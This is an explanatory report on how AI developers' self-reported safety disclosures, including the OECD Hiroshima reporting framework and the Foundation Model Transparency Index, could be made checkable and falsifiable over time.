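# How AI developers' self-reported safety disclosures can be made checkable and falsifiable over time

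## What it takes for a safety report to be checkable

Companies that develop advanced AI models publish self-reports on how they test those models for dangerous abilities, what the tests show and what precautions they take. Customers, legislators and insurers rely on these reports because they have little other information. Yet they can rarely tell whether a report is complete, whether it agrees with last year's, or whether it makes the testing look better than it was. Medicine, climate accounting and corporate reporting have faced much the same problem for longer.

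### What developers publish and what they keep

Most self-reports centre on evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves under stated conditions. Testers might ask the model 200 virology questions, or have it attack a practice network and count the break-ins. Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards (some call this a "model card" or "model report").

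A safety framework stays in use longer and sets out which risks the developer will test for, what results trigger action and what that action will be. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counted twelve developers that had published one after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. California and the European Union now attach legal duties to these documents. Developers also publish incident reports, which describe occasions when a model caused or nearly caused harm, and they answer questionnaires from governments and researchers.

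Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, list users, policymakers, investors and insurers among the people who need to know whether promised safeguards exist. These people did not watch the tests, and published scores rarely come with the exact test conditions. Readers also cannot see whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result. Developers never release some models outside the company. Brundage and colleagues note that even when developers let outside testers in, they typically do so under private contracts and can strongly influence the timing, the scope and what gets published.

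Developers have a good reason for some of this secrecy, since details of a safeguard help people who want to break it. They withhold parts of their work on chemical and biological threats for this reason. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) also points out that developers may be reluctant to release stress-test results that suggest inadequate safeguards. Outsiders can't tell which of these reasons explains a given omission.

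### Three failures

An invented developer, Halden, can illustrate what goes wrong.

*Inconsistency* is a conflict between two of the developer's own statements. Halden reported in 2025 that its model refused 97% of dangerous requests, but a chart in its 2026 report shows 91% for the same model and year, with no explanation. Two documents can also conflict, as when the system card says outside testers had three weeks of access and a blog post says six. So can statements to different audiences, as when Halden reports no serious incidents to the public but two to its insurer. An inconsistency needs explaining, but it doesn't prove deceit, since 91% might be an honest correction.

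An *omission* is something the developer knew, or had promised to report, and left out. For example, Halden's safety framework commits it to testing every new model for help with biological weapons, but the next system card contains no such test. Every sentence in that card may be true, so a reader can notice the omission only by knowing what the card should have included.

An *inflated claim* makes the testing or its results look better than the evidence supports. Halden writes that independent experts found no serious weakness in its model, but only four experts tested it, for two afternoons, and they used an earlier version. Selective reporting means running several tests or analyses and publishing only the favourable ones, so it combines an omission with an inflated claim. If Halden runs its refusal test under five settings and publishes only the best result, the published number is genuine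 but misleading.

### Checkable, falsifiable, true

A claim is *checkable* if an outsider can compare it with some other record or measurement. It is *falsifiable* if it is specific enough that some possible finding would show it to be false. A claim can have one property without the other. Suppose Halden reports 12 failures in 400 trials of a secret test on a model it never released. The claim is falsifiable because the test log could show a different number, but outsiders can't check it because they can't see the log. "We take safety seriously" is checkable, since outsiders can compare it with budgets and staff numbers, but it is too vague for any of those figures to refute.

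A claim can be checkable and falsifiable and still be false. Readers would want a false claim to have both properties, because then someone can catch it. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) gives the example of a doctor who announces, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". The doctor may be right, but nobody can verify the claim because nobody knows what "best" means here.

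"The model was rigorously tested" has the same weakness. Halden could repair it in five steps:

1. **Model version.** "We rigorously tested Halden-4.1, the version we released on 3 March 2026." Results from some earlier or internal version no longer count.
2. **Test.** "We gave Halden-4.1 the 200 requests for help with hacking in our published test set." The word "rigorously" can go, since readers can now judge the test for themselves.
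3. **Number of trials.** "We made each request ten times, 2,000 trials in all."
4. **Result.** "The model gave usable help in 38 of the 2,000 trials, or 1.9%."
5. **Date.** "We ran the trials between 9 and 13 February 2026." Readers can see that the test came before the release.

If an outsider repeats the 2,000 trials under the same conditions and gets usable help 160 times, Halden has misreported either the result or the conditions. A count of 45 would not show misreporting, because chance alone could easily explain the difference. Chance also limits what a small number of trials can show. A developer that reports no failures in 20 trials has not ruled out a true failure rate as high as 14%.

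Readers still do not know what else Halden knows but did not report. For example, it could have run the test several times and published only the best run. Halden could add, "This was our only run of the test on this version", but that claim, though falsifiable, would be very hard for outsiders to check.

### The unravelling argument

There is an argument that readers need not worry about this. *Good News and Bad News* (Grossman and Milgrom, 1981) showed that under certain conditions buyers treat silence as bad news, so sellers disclose everything voluntarily. Economists call this unravelling.

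For example, three firms might have models that score 90, 60 and 30 on a safety test. Buyers would pay a price equal to a model's score if they knew it. They know the three scores but not which firm has which.

| Firm | Score | Price if all stay silent | Price once A discloses | Price once B discloses too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 45 | 60 |
| C | 30 | 60 | 45 | 30 |

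If no firm discloses, buyers pay the average, 60. Firm A can get more by publishing its score of 90. Buyers then know that the two silent firms average 45, so B publishes its 60. Only C is left, and buyers can work out its score whether or not it publishes. The same reasoning applies to any group of silent firms with different scores, because the best firm always scores above the group's average and so has a reason to publish.

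Even a seller with no competitors may as well tell the whole truth, because buyers always assume the worst quality that fits the seller's statement. Grossman imagines a single seller of closed boxes of apples who may say how many are inside but may not lie. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples," buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. They conclude that a box with no label is empty.

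For AI developers, the reward for good safety results would be customers' business, trust or lighter regulation. If the argument held for AI, readers could infer that a developer that published no result for a dangerous ability had a bad one.

### Where unravelling stops

The argument works only if buyers know that the firm has the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not harm the business itself. One answer in that line of work is that outsiders cannot tell whether a manager has anything to release. Suppose each of the three firms has a twin that has a model of the same quality but never ran the test. Buyers know that three of the six firms have scores, but not which three.

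The tested firms whose models are worth 90 and 60 still disclose. The tested firm whose model is worth 30 now stays silent, as do the three untested firms. The four silent firms' models are worth 90, 60, 30 and 30, so buyers pay the average of 52.5 for each. The bad firm therefore earns 22.5 more than it would by disclosing. Buyers cannot pay silent firms less without being unfair, because three of the four have no test results to disclose. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises the later models of disclosure as showing that unravelling fails when a sender cannot prove that it lacks evidence. Readers of a system card are in the same position as these buyers whenever they do not know which tests the developer ran.

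Milgrom acknowledged that his basic model also assumes buyers can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". In a variant where the buyer can take in only a limited number of results, the seller reports the most favourable ones. Similarly, a developer with 20 results and a reader who will look at only five would publish the best five. Milgrom's buyer knows that 20 results exist and assumes that the other 15 are no better than the worst of the five, but a reader who doesn't know the total cannot make that correction.

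Lying must also carry a penalty. Grossman rules out lying because, he argues, a seller who can prove a claim at no cost would guarantee it, and buyers would ignore any claim without a guarantee. When claims are unverifiable and there is no penalty for a false one, Firm C writes 90 just as Firm A does. Buyers learn to disregard the number, and all three firms are back at 60.

Disclosure can itself harm a developer, for instance by exposing a safeguard to attackers. When disclosure has a cost, firms below some threshold stay silent, a result that *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) traces to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983). If publishing costs 20 in the three-firm example, A still gains by publishing (70 against 60), but B would get only 40, so it prefers to stay silent and receive the same price as C, 45. However, *Random Disclosure Costs*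 (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that full disclosure can survive positive costs, especially when extreme outcomes are common or when the cost varies.

Readers also may not reason as the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people played a simple game in which a sender could reveal or withhold private information. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the withheld information, at least without repeated feedback.

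Asking every firm the same question partly solves this problem. Suppose all six firms are asked every year, "Did you run this test on your current model? If yes, give the score. If no, say so." The firms that didn't run the test can truthfully answer "no." The firm that scored 30 can report its score, leave the answer blank or lie. In a free-form report, readers wouldn't notice a missing score, but here a blank gives the firm away because every other firm had a harmless answer available.

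The firm can still falsely answer "no", and if it faces no penalty for lying, it is again grouped with the untested firms at 52.5. A fixed question therefore mostly replaces omissions with false statements. This helps because other evidence can contradict a false statement but not an omission, though someone has to have that evidence.

### Four comparisons that can expose a false report

The easiest evidence to get is the developer's earlier reports. Zhu compared successive versions of safety frameworks and looked at eight revisions for which the developer had published some account of the changes. Those accounts did not describe 64% of the 392 material changes clearly enough for a reader to learn what had changed and in which direction, and did not mention 30% even as a general theme. By the first measure, 70% of changes that weakened a commitment went unannounced, compared with 52% of changes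 that strengthened one. Language models did the first and repeat passes of the coding, and no person besides Zhu coded independently. The coders disagreed mainly about how much detail counts as an announcement, so the range from 30% to 64% is a better guide than either figure alone.

One of these changes made a commitment harder to falsify. Google DeepMind had tied a threshold to AI research speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the pace of 2020–2024. The next version replaced the example figure and the dates with "historical rates", though the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

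Comparing reports over time requires an archive, which developers do not always keep. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced with changed text under the same address or version label. The figures must also mean the same thing each year. A developer that changes its method can keep them comparable by recalculating all the earlier years' figures with the new method. Even then, comparison will not reveal a false figure that a developer repeats every year.

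Readers can find omissions in a safety report by comparing it with what the developer earlier promised to include, but only if they have the promise as first made. OpenAI committed in an early framework to "continue to enable external research and government access". Zhu reports that the next version kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and that none of the twelve items in OpenAI's list of changes mentioned this. A reader who checked OpenAI against the newer version alone would not have seen that the commitment had been weakened. Prospective registration applies the same idea to a single test. The developer puts the plan on public record before anyone knows the result, so readers can later tell if the test was dropped or changed.

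A third way to check a report is to compare it with what the developer told someone else. Halden has reason to look safe to a regulator and capable to a customer, and its insurer wants a list of past incidents. Statements for different audiences are hard to keep consistent unless they are true. But few people see more than one of them, and it usually takes a lawsuit, a leak or a regulator with the power to demand documents to bring two versions together.

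An outsider can check a published figure by running the same test, or a comparable one, and comparing the results. This is the only comparison that does not depend on the developer having contradicted itself. Government institutes in Britain and the United States already test some models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that this testing has found safety problems that developers then fixed. Independent testing takes more resources than reading old documents, and it requires access to the right version of the model. The results also become outdated, in some respects within days or weeks, as developers adjust their systems.

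Some claims in a safety report concern the developer's conduct, such as how often it ran its own test or whether its safety staff objected to the release. Checking them takes someone who can read the developer's logs and interview its employees, because testing the model cannot reveal this information. Accountants call the result assurance, meaning an independent professional's stated opinion on whether a report is accurate.

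## The G7 reporting framework for AI developers

The Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework is the closest thing AI developers have to a yearly self-report. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs it as a voluntary questionnaire and publishes the answers in full. Every participant in a given round gets the same questions, so a missing answer should be easy to notice.

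The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, started the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in May 2023. That December, its ministers adopted a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for AI developers, including identifying risks and reporting publicly on their systems. The G7 then asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether organisations followed the code. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft questionnaire between July and September 2024, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024). The OECD launched the first version in February 2025.

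That version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions in seven sections on risk evaluation, security, transparency, governance, the labelling of AI-generated content, safety research and benefits to society. Most questions were open-ended, with no page limit, and filers had to confirm that their answers were accurate to the best of their knowledge.

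The OECD lists 25 reports for 2025. The filers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, but not Meta or xAI. Telecoms operators, consultancies and a Korean preparatory school also filed.

### What three developers wrote about testing

Version 1 included a question about how organisations test whether a model is fit to move beyond development. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI said it used "rigorous red-teaming processes", in which people or programs attack the model to find its weaknesses. For example, it said that before launching GPT-4o it had worked with more than 100 external red teamers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. The claim that the processes were rigorous is too vague to refute, but a list of the testers could refute the GPT-4o figures. OpenAI gave no such count for its model o1, but it named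 two outside organisations that had tested it, METR and Apollo. Either could contradict OpenAI if it had misdescribed their work.

Anthropic answered the same question by referring to a section of the Transparency Hub on its own website. In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), seven of the eight answers on risk evaluation are references of this kind, and the eighth is "yes". The OECD has kept the 2025 filing, so Anthropic cannot quietly rewrite it, but the filing itself contains little information. Anyone who follows the references today reaches the current version of a live page, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*. There, the company wrote that it "regularly" updates its usage policy and detection methods, but gave no interval.

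Microsoft wrote much more in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). It explained that one AI model plays a hostile user, a second model judges the resulting conversations, and staff compare the second model's judgments with those of humans. It did not say how often the model's and humans' judgments agreed. It also reported that its free red-teaming tool had more than 2,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone could check that figure, but it measures the tool's popularity rather than the safety of Microsoft's models.

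| Developer | Claim | What would refute it | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More than 100 external red teamers worked on GPT-4o | A complete list with 80 names | Anyone with the list |
| OpenAI | Red-team assessments "may" also take place periodically | Nothing | Nobody |
| Anthropic | It publishes a system card or addendum with each model release | A release with neither | Any reader |
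| Anthropic | All staff learn about its safety framework when they join | A new employee who heard nothing about it | Employees |
| Microsoft | A team independent of product teams manually red-teams all high-risk models | A high-risk model that only its product team tested | Employees, or an auditor |
| Microsoft | It made "significant improvements" to its risk measurement in 2024 | Nothing | Nobody |

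Anthropic's claim about system cards is the most useful of the six because it is the easiest to check. A reader needs only a list of the company's releases to test it. Anthropic's filing is also by far the shortest of the three, so a longer filing is not necessarily easier to check. None of the three companies gave a failure rate or any other test result in its answer to the testing question.

### Scope and missing numbers

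The OECD analysed the first 20 submissions in September 2025. It found that larger technology firms tended to look at risks to society as a whole and had more advanced evaluation methods, while other organisations concentrated on particular applications. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Consumer-facing companies published system cards, but firms that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts, which the public cannot see. The OECD acknowledged in its summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, that comparability across reports was "sometimes limited". Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'*, attributed the wide variation partly to the unstructured questionnaire.

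The OECD later wrote on its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page that this analysis had covered 25 reports, but five of those have publication dates between October and December 2025, after the analysis came out. The error is harmless, and anyone can catch it because the OECD dates every report.

Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) compared 24 submissions in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a review for two American research organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The submissions ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed company policy with material on specific models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. Eight wrote chiefly as developers and six as deployers, meaning organisations that put AI systems to use. If one company describes its general policy on red teaming and another describes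 the red teaming of a single model, a reader cannot tell which company tests more.

The same review found that organisations described red teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores, and most did not separate what they already did from what they planned to do. Bogen and colleagues attribute this partly to the wording of the questions. Many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer truthfully without revealing how often it does X or how well it works. They report no case in which the framework exposed a false statement, but they were not looking for one, and the responses contained few claims specific enough to be shown false.

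### What version 2.0 does to comparison

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. OECD (2026) describes it as simpler and more structured, with small and medium-sized firms particularly in mind. Filers now state whether they are model developers, application developers or deployers. The new version also includes questions on AI agents, which act with some independence. IT Brief UK reported that Microsoft, itself a filer, had contributed to the task force behind the revision.

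At least fifteen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, have now filed under both versions of the framework. Anyone comparing a company's two filings has to check first how the questions changed, because the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* replaced many open questions with tick-boxes.

| Subject | Version 1 | Version 2.0 | Effect on comparison |
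|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Describe how you test | Tick any of 17 practices, then describe how you decide to deploy | A standard list, but no request to explain how a test works |
| Outside testers | Do you use independent experts, and how? | Tick a box for independent red teaming, and say whether a government AI institute took part | A plain answer that the institute could contradict |
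| Capability thresholds | Part of a general question about classifying risks | A separate required question | An answer to compare with the developer's safety framework |
| Published results | Do your documents include "details and results" of evaluations? | Do they include a "summary of results"? | A developer could publish less and still answer yes |
| Updates to reports | How often, and how do you cover significant new releases? | Tick "at or before major product releases", or describe another schedule | Smaller releases drop out of the standard answer |
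| Security reviews | How often? | Tick a box for reviewing measures "regularly" | The interval disappears |

These changes affect the claims that were easiest to falsify in 2025. OpenAI reported more than 100 red teamers in response to a question that has since been removed. The nearest item in version 2.0 is the box for independent red teaming, which a company can tick whether it used 100 testers or two. The company could give the number in an optional comment, but readers could infer nothing from its absence. Similarly, if Anthropic stopped publishing cards for minor releases, it could still truthfully tick the new box for major ones, and that answer would look consistent with its earlier statement about cards for "each model release."

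Tick-boxes do make a company's reports easier to compare across years, if the OECD keeps the wording. Anyone can then list the boxes that a company ticked in 2026 and left empty in 2027. But this list shows which precautions were dropped only if an empty box means "no", and in version 2.0 it often doesn't. On secure testing, for instance, filers may tick boxes "at the level of detail they consider appropriate" or write a general description instead. A company that has dropped a precaution then looks the same as one that chose to give less detail. The question on controls for AI agents avoids this problem by including a box for "not currently implemented".

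The wording may not last, however. Participants in the first round suggested updating the questionnaire every year to keep up with new risks, which would restart the comparison each time. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit organisation that grades AI companies on safety, kept the previous edition's questions in its own company survey so that answers would stay comparable. Bogen and colleagues propose a stable core of questions with a changeable part around it. The OECD could also have asked returning organisations to answer the old testing question once more alongside the new one, much as countries recalculate past greenhouse gas figures when their methods change, but Version 2.0 does not do this.

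The OECD promised a second analysis, based on submissions received by 1 September 2026. It had not published one by early December.

### Rules without verification

According to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions* as of mid-2026, its staff check that a filer comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but not whether the answers are true. Organisations that complete the questionnaire may appear under the "HAIP Brand", a public listing that the OECD says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. The OECD may remove an organisation that gave inaccurate information or acted against its own filing, but since the OECD does not look for errors, someone else would have to find the evidence.

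The timetable is also loose. The same rules require a new report at least every 12 months, but the announcement of version 2.0 "invited" organisations to update theirs annually. The first reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are dated 15 April 2025, and their second reports are dated 2 October 2026, more than 17 months later. At the end of November 2026, nine organisations from the first round, including Amazon and SoftBank, had no second report on the list.

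Anyone can also compare the list with organisations' pledges in a few minutes, because both are public and carry names and dates. When the OECD launched version 2.0, it named 55 organisations that had pledged to use it. Six months later, about 20 of them had a report on the list. Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral AI, a French model developer, were among those without one. Some may still file, since the OECD accepts reports all year. The comparison can show that a report is missing, but it can't test a report's contents.

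### Does a light format earn its keep?

The argument for this design is that a stricter one would attract fewer organisations, since participation is voluntary. A questionnaire that only a handful of large companies can complete would reveal little about the rest of the industry. Six of the 24 organisations in Bogen and colleagues' review had fewer than 250 employees. According to the OECD's post also titled *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, several participants objected strongly when researchers presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025. They feared that rankings would discourage participation and reward companies for looking good. The OECD's analysis records a related worry that ranking could penalise honesty, because a company that admits to a 5% failure rate might score below one that reports nothing.

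Filings rose from 25 in 2025 to 35 in 2026 under version 2.0, but the simpler form may not be the reason. Ten of the 2026 filers are French, whereas no French organisation filed in 2025, and the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris during France's presidency of the G7. Recruitment by the host country could explain the whole increase. A light format also wasn't enough to persuade every organisation that knew the scheme well, since Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force for the original framework had filed.

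The objections are also more about ranking than about precise questions. First-round participants themselves asked for structured response options and separate tracks for different kinds of organisation. Some people told Bogen and colleagues that the open format could put companies off because they had to spend time deciding what to include. A fixed question such as "How many trials did you run?" may take less work to answer than an essay on testing, provided the company kept count. But the company loses the freedom to leave out an awkward number, and large developers have more reason to mind that than small firms do. Nobody has tested this by giving similar organisations different questionnaires, and the evidence on motives comes mainly from organisations that chose to file.

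Concern for small firms is a weak reason to ask large developers for so little. Version 2.0 already sorts organisations by role, so the OECD could ask model developers for the model version, number of trials and result of each major safety test without asking small deployers any more questions. At present, only one of the 31 numbered questions, on the sources of training data, is meant for model developers alone.

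## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers from Stanford and other American universities score AI companies on what they disclose about their leading models. ("Foundation model" is the researchers' term for a large, general-purpose AI model.) They answer 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's disclosures, and the company's score is the number of yes answers. The researchers decide whether a disclosure is good enough, whereas companies that answer the OECD's questionnaire judge their own answers. The researchers published editions in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025, which makes the index one of the few records of how AI companies' disclosures have changed.

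### How a company earns a point

The researchers call each question an indicator. Each indicator has a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it and, since 2025, an example of a good answer. Under the notes for "data size", a developer should state the amount of training data in units such as words or images, to one significant figure. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, instead gave the number of parameters in its model. The *AI21 Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, the centre that houses the index, records a score of 0 because this number measures the size of the model, not the data.

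Safety tests are a small part of the index. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including tests of its abilities and risks, and 36 cover its distribution, use and effects.

In 2023 the researchers searched the internet for the evidence. In 2024 they asked companies to write reports answering all 100 questions, which could include information the companies had never published. They asked again in 2025, but only 7 of the 23 companies they contacted agreed, compared with 14 of 19 the year before. The researchers then compiled reports on six other companies from public documents.

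For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two team members scored each of the 1,300 answers separately, agreed on 89.4% of them and settled the rest by discussion. An outside group might agree with the team's scores less often, just as firms that rate corporate sustainability often disagree with each other.

Each company then saw its scores and had a week to start contesting them. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on 18.9 indicators, which raised their scores by 9.7 points. This process mainly catches researchers' mistakes that lowered a company's score, since a company has no reason to contest a point it did not deserve.

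### Three editions of scores

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Nine companies received scores in both 2024 and 2025.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
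| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral AI | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |

The questions were the same in 2023 and 2024, so they cannot explain the rise in scores between those years. Much of the rise came from companies publishing more. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) found that information companies first made public during the 2024 process added 14.2 points to the average score. AI21's score for the same model rose by 50 points in seven months.

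### Where companies went silent

Because the researchers return to the same companies, readers can put two years' answers side by side. In 2024 AI21 disclosed that training its model had taken 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and had caused 200 to 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. In 2025, when the researchers asked about its newer model Jamba 1.6, AI21 gave none of these figures. On environmental effects, it referred to its computing suppliers' sustainability programmes. (The 2025 paper misprints the old emissions figure as "2 – 300" tonnes, an error that anyone can correct from the 2024 edition.)

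Wan and colleagues found other retreats by comparing the two years:

| Company | Subject | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Amount of training data | 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) | No figure |
| OpenAI | Supplier of computing power | Microsoft Azure | No answer |
| OpenAI | How it enforces its usage rules | Human reviewers, automated detection, warnings and bans | A remark that the model can refuse some image requests |
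| Meta | Chips used in training | 16,000 of a named type | The type and total hours, but not the number |
| Meta | Behaviour it restricts in the model | Three categories, with examples | No answer |
| Amazon | How it handles new model versions | Version labels, notice to customers and time to switch | A statement that it does not disclose this for its newer models |

These answers mostly concern different models. The companies let the old facts stand but declined to give the same facts about a successor. AI21 had already shown that it could produce such figures, so it is less likely that it stayed silent in 2025 because it didn't know them. The new figures need not be embarrassing, since companies can have other reasons to withhold them. Google, for example, argued that publishing its computing figures could reveal trade secrets to competitors.

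Asking companies a fixed list of questions also puts some of their refusals to disclose information on record. In 2025, Amazon acknowledged that it does not disclose the information for 33 of the 100 indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30.

However, yes-or-no scoring doesn't capture smaller losses of detail. In 2024, AI21 said it had trained its model on 768 chips of one type and 2,048 of another. In 2025, it wrote "about 1,500 processors", split roughly 60:40 between two manufacturers, and still earned the point. A reader would have to read the answers to notice the difference.

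### Why the average fell

The average score fell by 17 points in the 2025 index, but the researchers had also changed which companies and indicators it covered, so the fall could come from those changes as well as from what companies did. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) announced the results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, and HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeated the finding.

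The published scores show how much came from the change of companies. Five developers left the index after 2024 and four joined it.

| Step | Average before | Average after | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the five that left | 57.9 | 55.3 | 2.6 |
| Move the remaining nine from 2024 to 2025 | 55.3 | 49.2 | 6.1 |
| Add the four that joined | 49.2 | 40.7 | 8.5 |

Nearly two thirds of the fall therefore comes from a change in which companies were scored. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5, while the five that left had averaged about 63.

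The remaining 6.1 points are not all due to companies' conduct either. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but had the researchers write them in 2025, and the two account for 4.7 of the 6.1 points. The average score of the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years fell only from 56.0 to 54.1. IBM and Writer gained a combined 47 points, while the other five lost a combined 60.

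The fall of 1.9 points doesn't show how much disclosure changed, because the indicators changed too. The researchers kept nine as they were, derived 36 from old ones and wrote 55 new ones. Some became harder to satisfy. A company could once earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained for. Others became easier, such as the one that now requires companies to name only their five largest data sources rather than all of them. The fall might hide an improvement if the new indicators are harder overall, and would understate the decline if they are easier.

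Comparing companies avoids part of this problem, since they all faced the same new questions. Meta and IBM were four points apart in 2024 and 64 points apart in 2025. A test that became equally harder for everyone could not have produced that gap. The new questions may have suited IBM better, or IBM may have worked harder on its answers, almost all of which follow the format of the researchers' examples. But there is good evidence that Meta's transparency really declined, since it withheld facts it had given before and published no technical report for its Llama 4 model.

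Rescoring the 2024 reports on the 2025 indicators would better separate the effect of the new indicators from changes in developers' conduct. Suppose a developer scored 60 on the old indicators in 2024 and 40 on the new ones in 2025. If its 2024 report would have scored 45 on the new indicators, the change of indicators explains 15 points of the fall and the developer's conduct explains the other five.

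Rescoring would work reasonably well for the 36 derived indicators but badly for the 55 new ones. Nobody asked the companies those questions in 2024, so a missing answer would not mean that a company had refused to give one. The researchers would have to search the companies' 2024 documents for the answers. They could have avoided this by asking both sets of questions in 2025, although that would have lengthened an already long form.

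An easier check would be to add up the points on the nine unchanged indicators for the nine companies scored in both years. Wan and colleagues compare the answers on these indicators but report examples rather than totals. Nine indicators are a small sample and may not represent the other 91.

A second year of the new indicators would also help. Stanford had published no 2026 edition by early December 2026.

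### Who writes the report

In 2025 the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six whose reports the researchers compiled averaged 25. One reason is that a company can publish new facts in its report, while a researcher can only find what is already public. The difference was largest on the indicators for data, computing power and other resources. On 59% of those indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point.

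The companies that declined may also be more secretive in general. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators that depend on already public material, such as terms of use or a model's change log. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of six points, while the others averaged 3.5. Secrecy therefore seems to explain part of the gap, but a company's score also depends on how much work it puts into the form.

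Companies also choose which model to submit, with guidance from the researchers. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that a developer could pick its most transparent model instead of its most important one, and that they could not check whether one had done so.

### What companies disclose about their tests

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their model's abilities in 2025, but only AI21 and IBM released the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat the tests. No company disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. A model that has already seen the questions may have memorised the answers, in which case its score overstates its ability.

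Companies disclosed less about risks. Four (AI21, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release, but only IBM made such a test repeatable. Five companies named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence on how well their safeguards worked, but outsiders could not repeat those tests. Wan and colleagues suggest that good results on ability help to sell a model, while results on risk may expose a company to lawsuits.

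These counts are more useful here than the total score because they show which published results an outsider could check. A company could get no points for testing and still score above 80 overall.

### A disclosed figure can still be wrong

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a company a point for disclosing something, without investigating whether it is true. In some cases, a company can also earn a point by explaining why it won't answer. AI21 wrote that its contracts forbid it to name its data suppliers or say what it pays them. This reply scored 0 on the question about who the suppliers are and 1 on the question about payment, because a contractual ban counts as an answer under the notes to the payment question.

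Disclosure at least gives readers something to check. In 2024 Writer, an American developer, reported that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days, using a total of 910,000 chip-hours. But running 1,024 chips for 74 days would use about 1.8 million chip-hours, twice the reported total. Half the chips may have been idle, or one of the figures may be wrong. Bommasani and colleagues repeat both figures without mentioning the discrepancy, and the new disclosures helped raise Writer's score.

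Wan and colleagues assessed IBM's Granite 3.3, but the risk results they quote from IBM's report are seven scores for a Granite 3.0 model. Readers can notice the mismatch only because IBM named the version it had tested.

The centre behind the index has partnerships with Google and with IBM, which has the highest score in the index's history. The researchers disclosed the partnerships and wrote that they did not affect the results. Google scored 41, which suggests that a partnership does not guarantee a high score. Anyone can check individual scores because the researchers publish the answers and their reasons.

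### AI agents as searchers

The 2025 edition took the team a year to produce. To see whether AI could reduce the work, the researchers built an agent on Anthropic's Claude 4 and had it search for evidence on the six companies that had not written reports. The agent could read PDFs and make up to ten searches per indicator, but only on sites the researchers had specified for each company.

For the average company, the agent missed information the researchers had found on 8 of the 100 indicators and found information they had missed on 13. It did best on policies and other material scattered across many web pages, and worst on data and computing power, where the evidence is often deep in a few technical documents. It also returned passages that looked relevant but were not, so people still had to check its findings. Current agents would probably do better, since Claude 4 dates from 2025.

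The result also casts some doubt on the first edition, in 2023, when people did all the searching. If they overlooked as much then as they did in 2025, some of the low scores in the first edition reflect documents they missed rather than information companies withheld.

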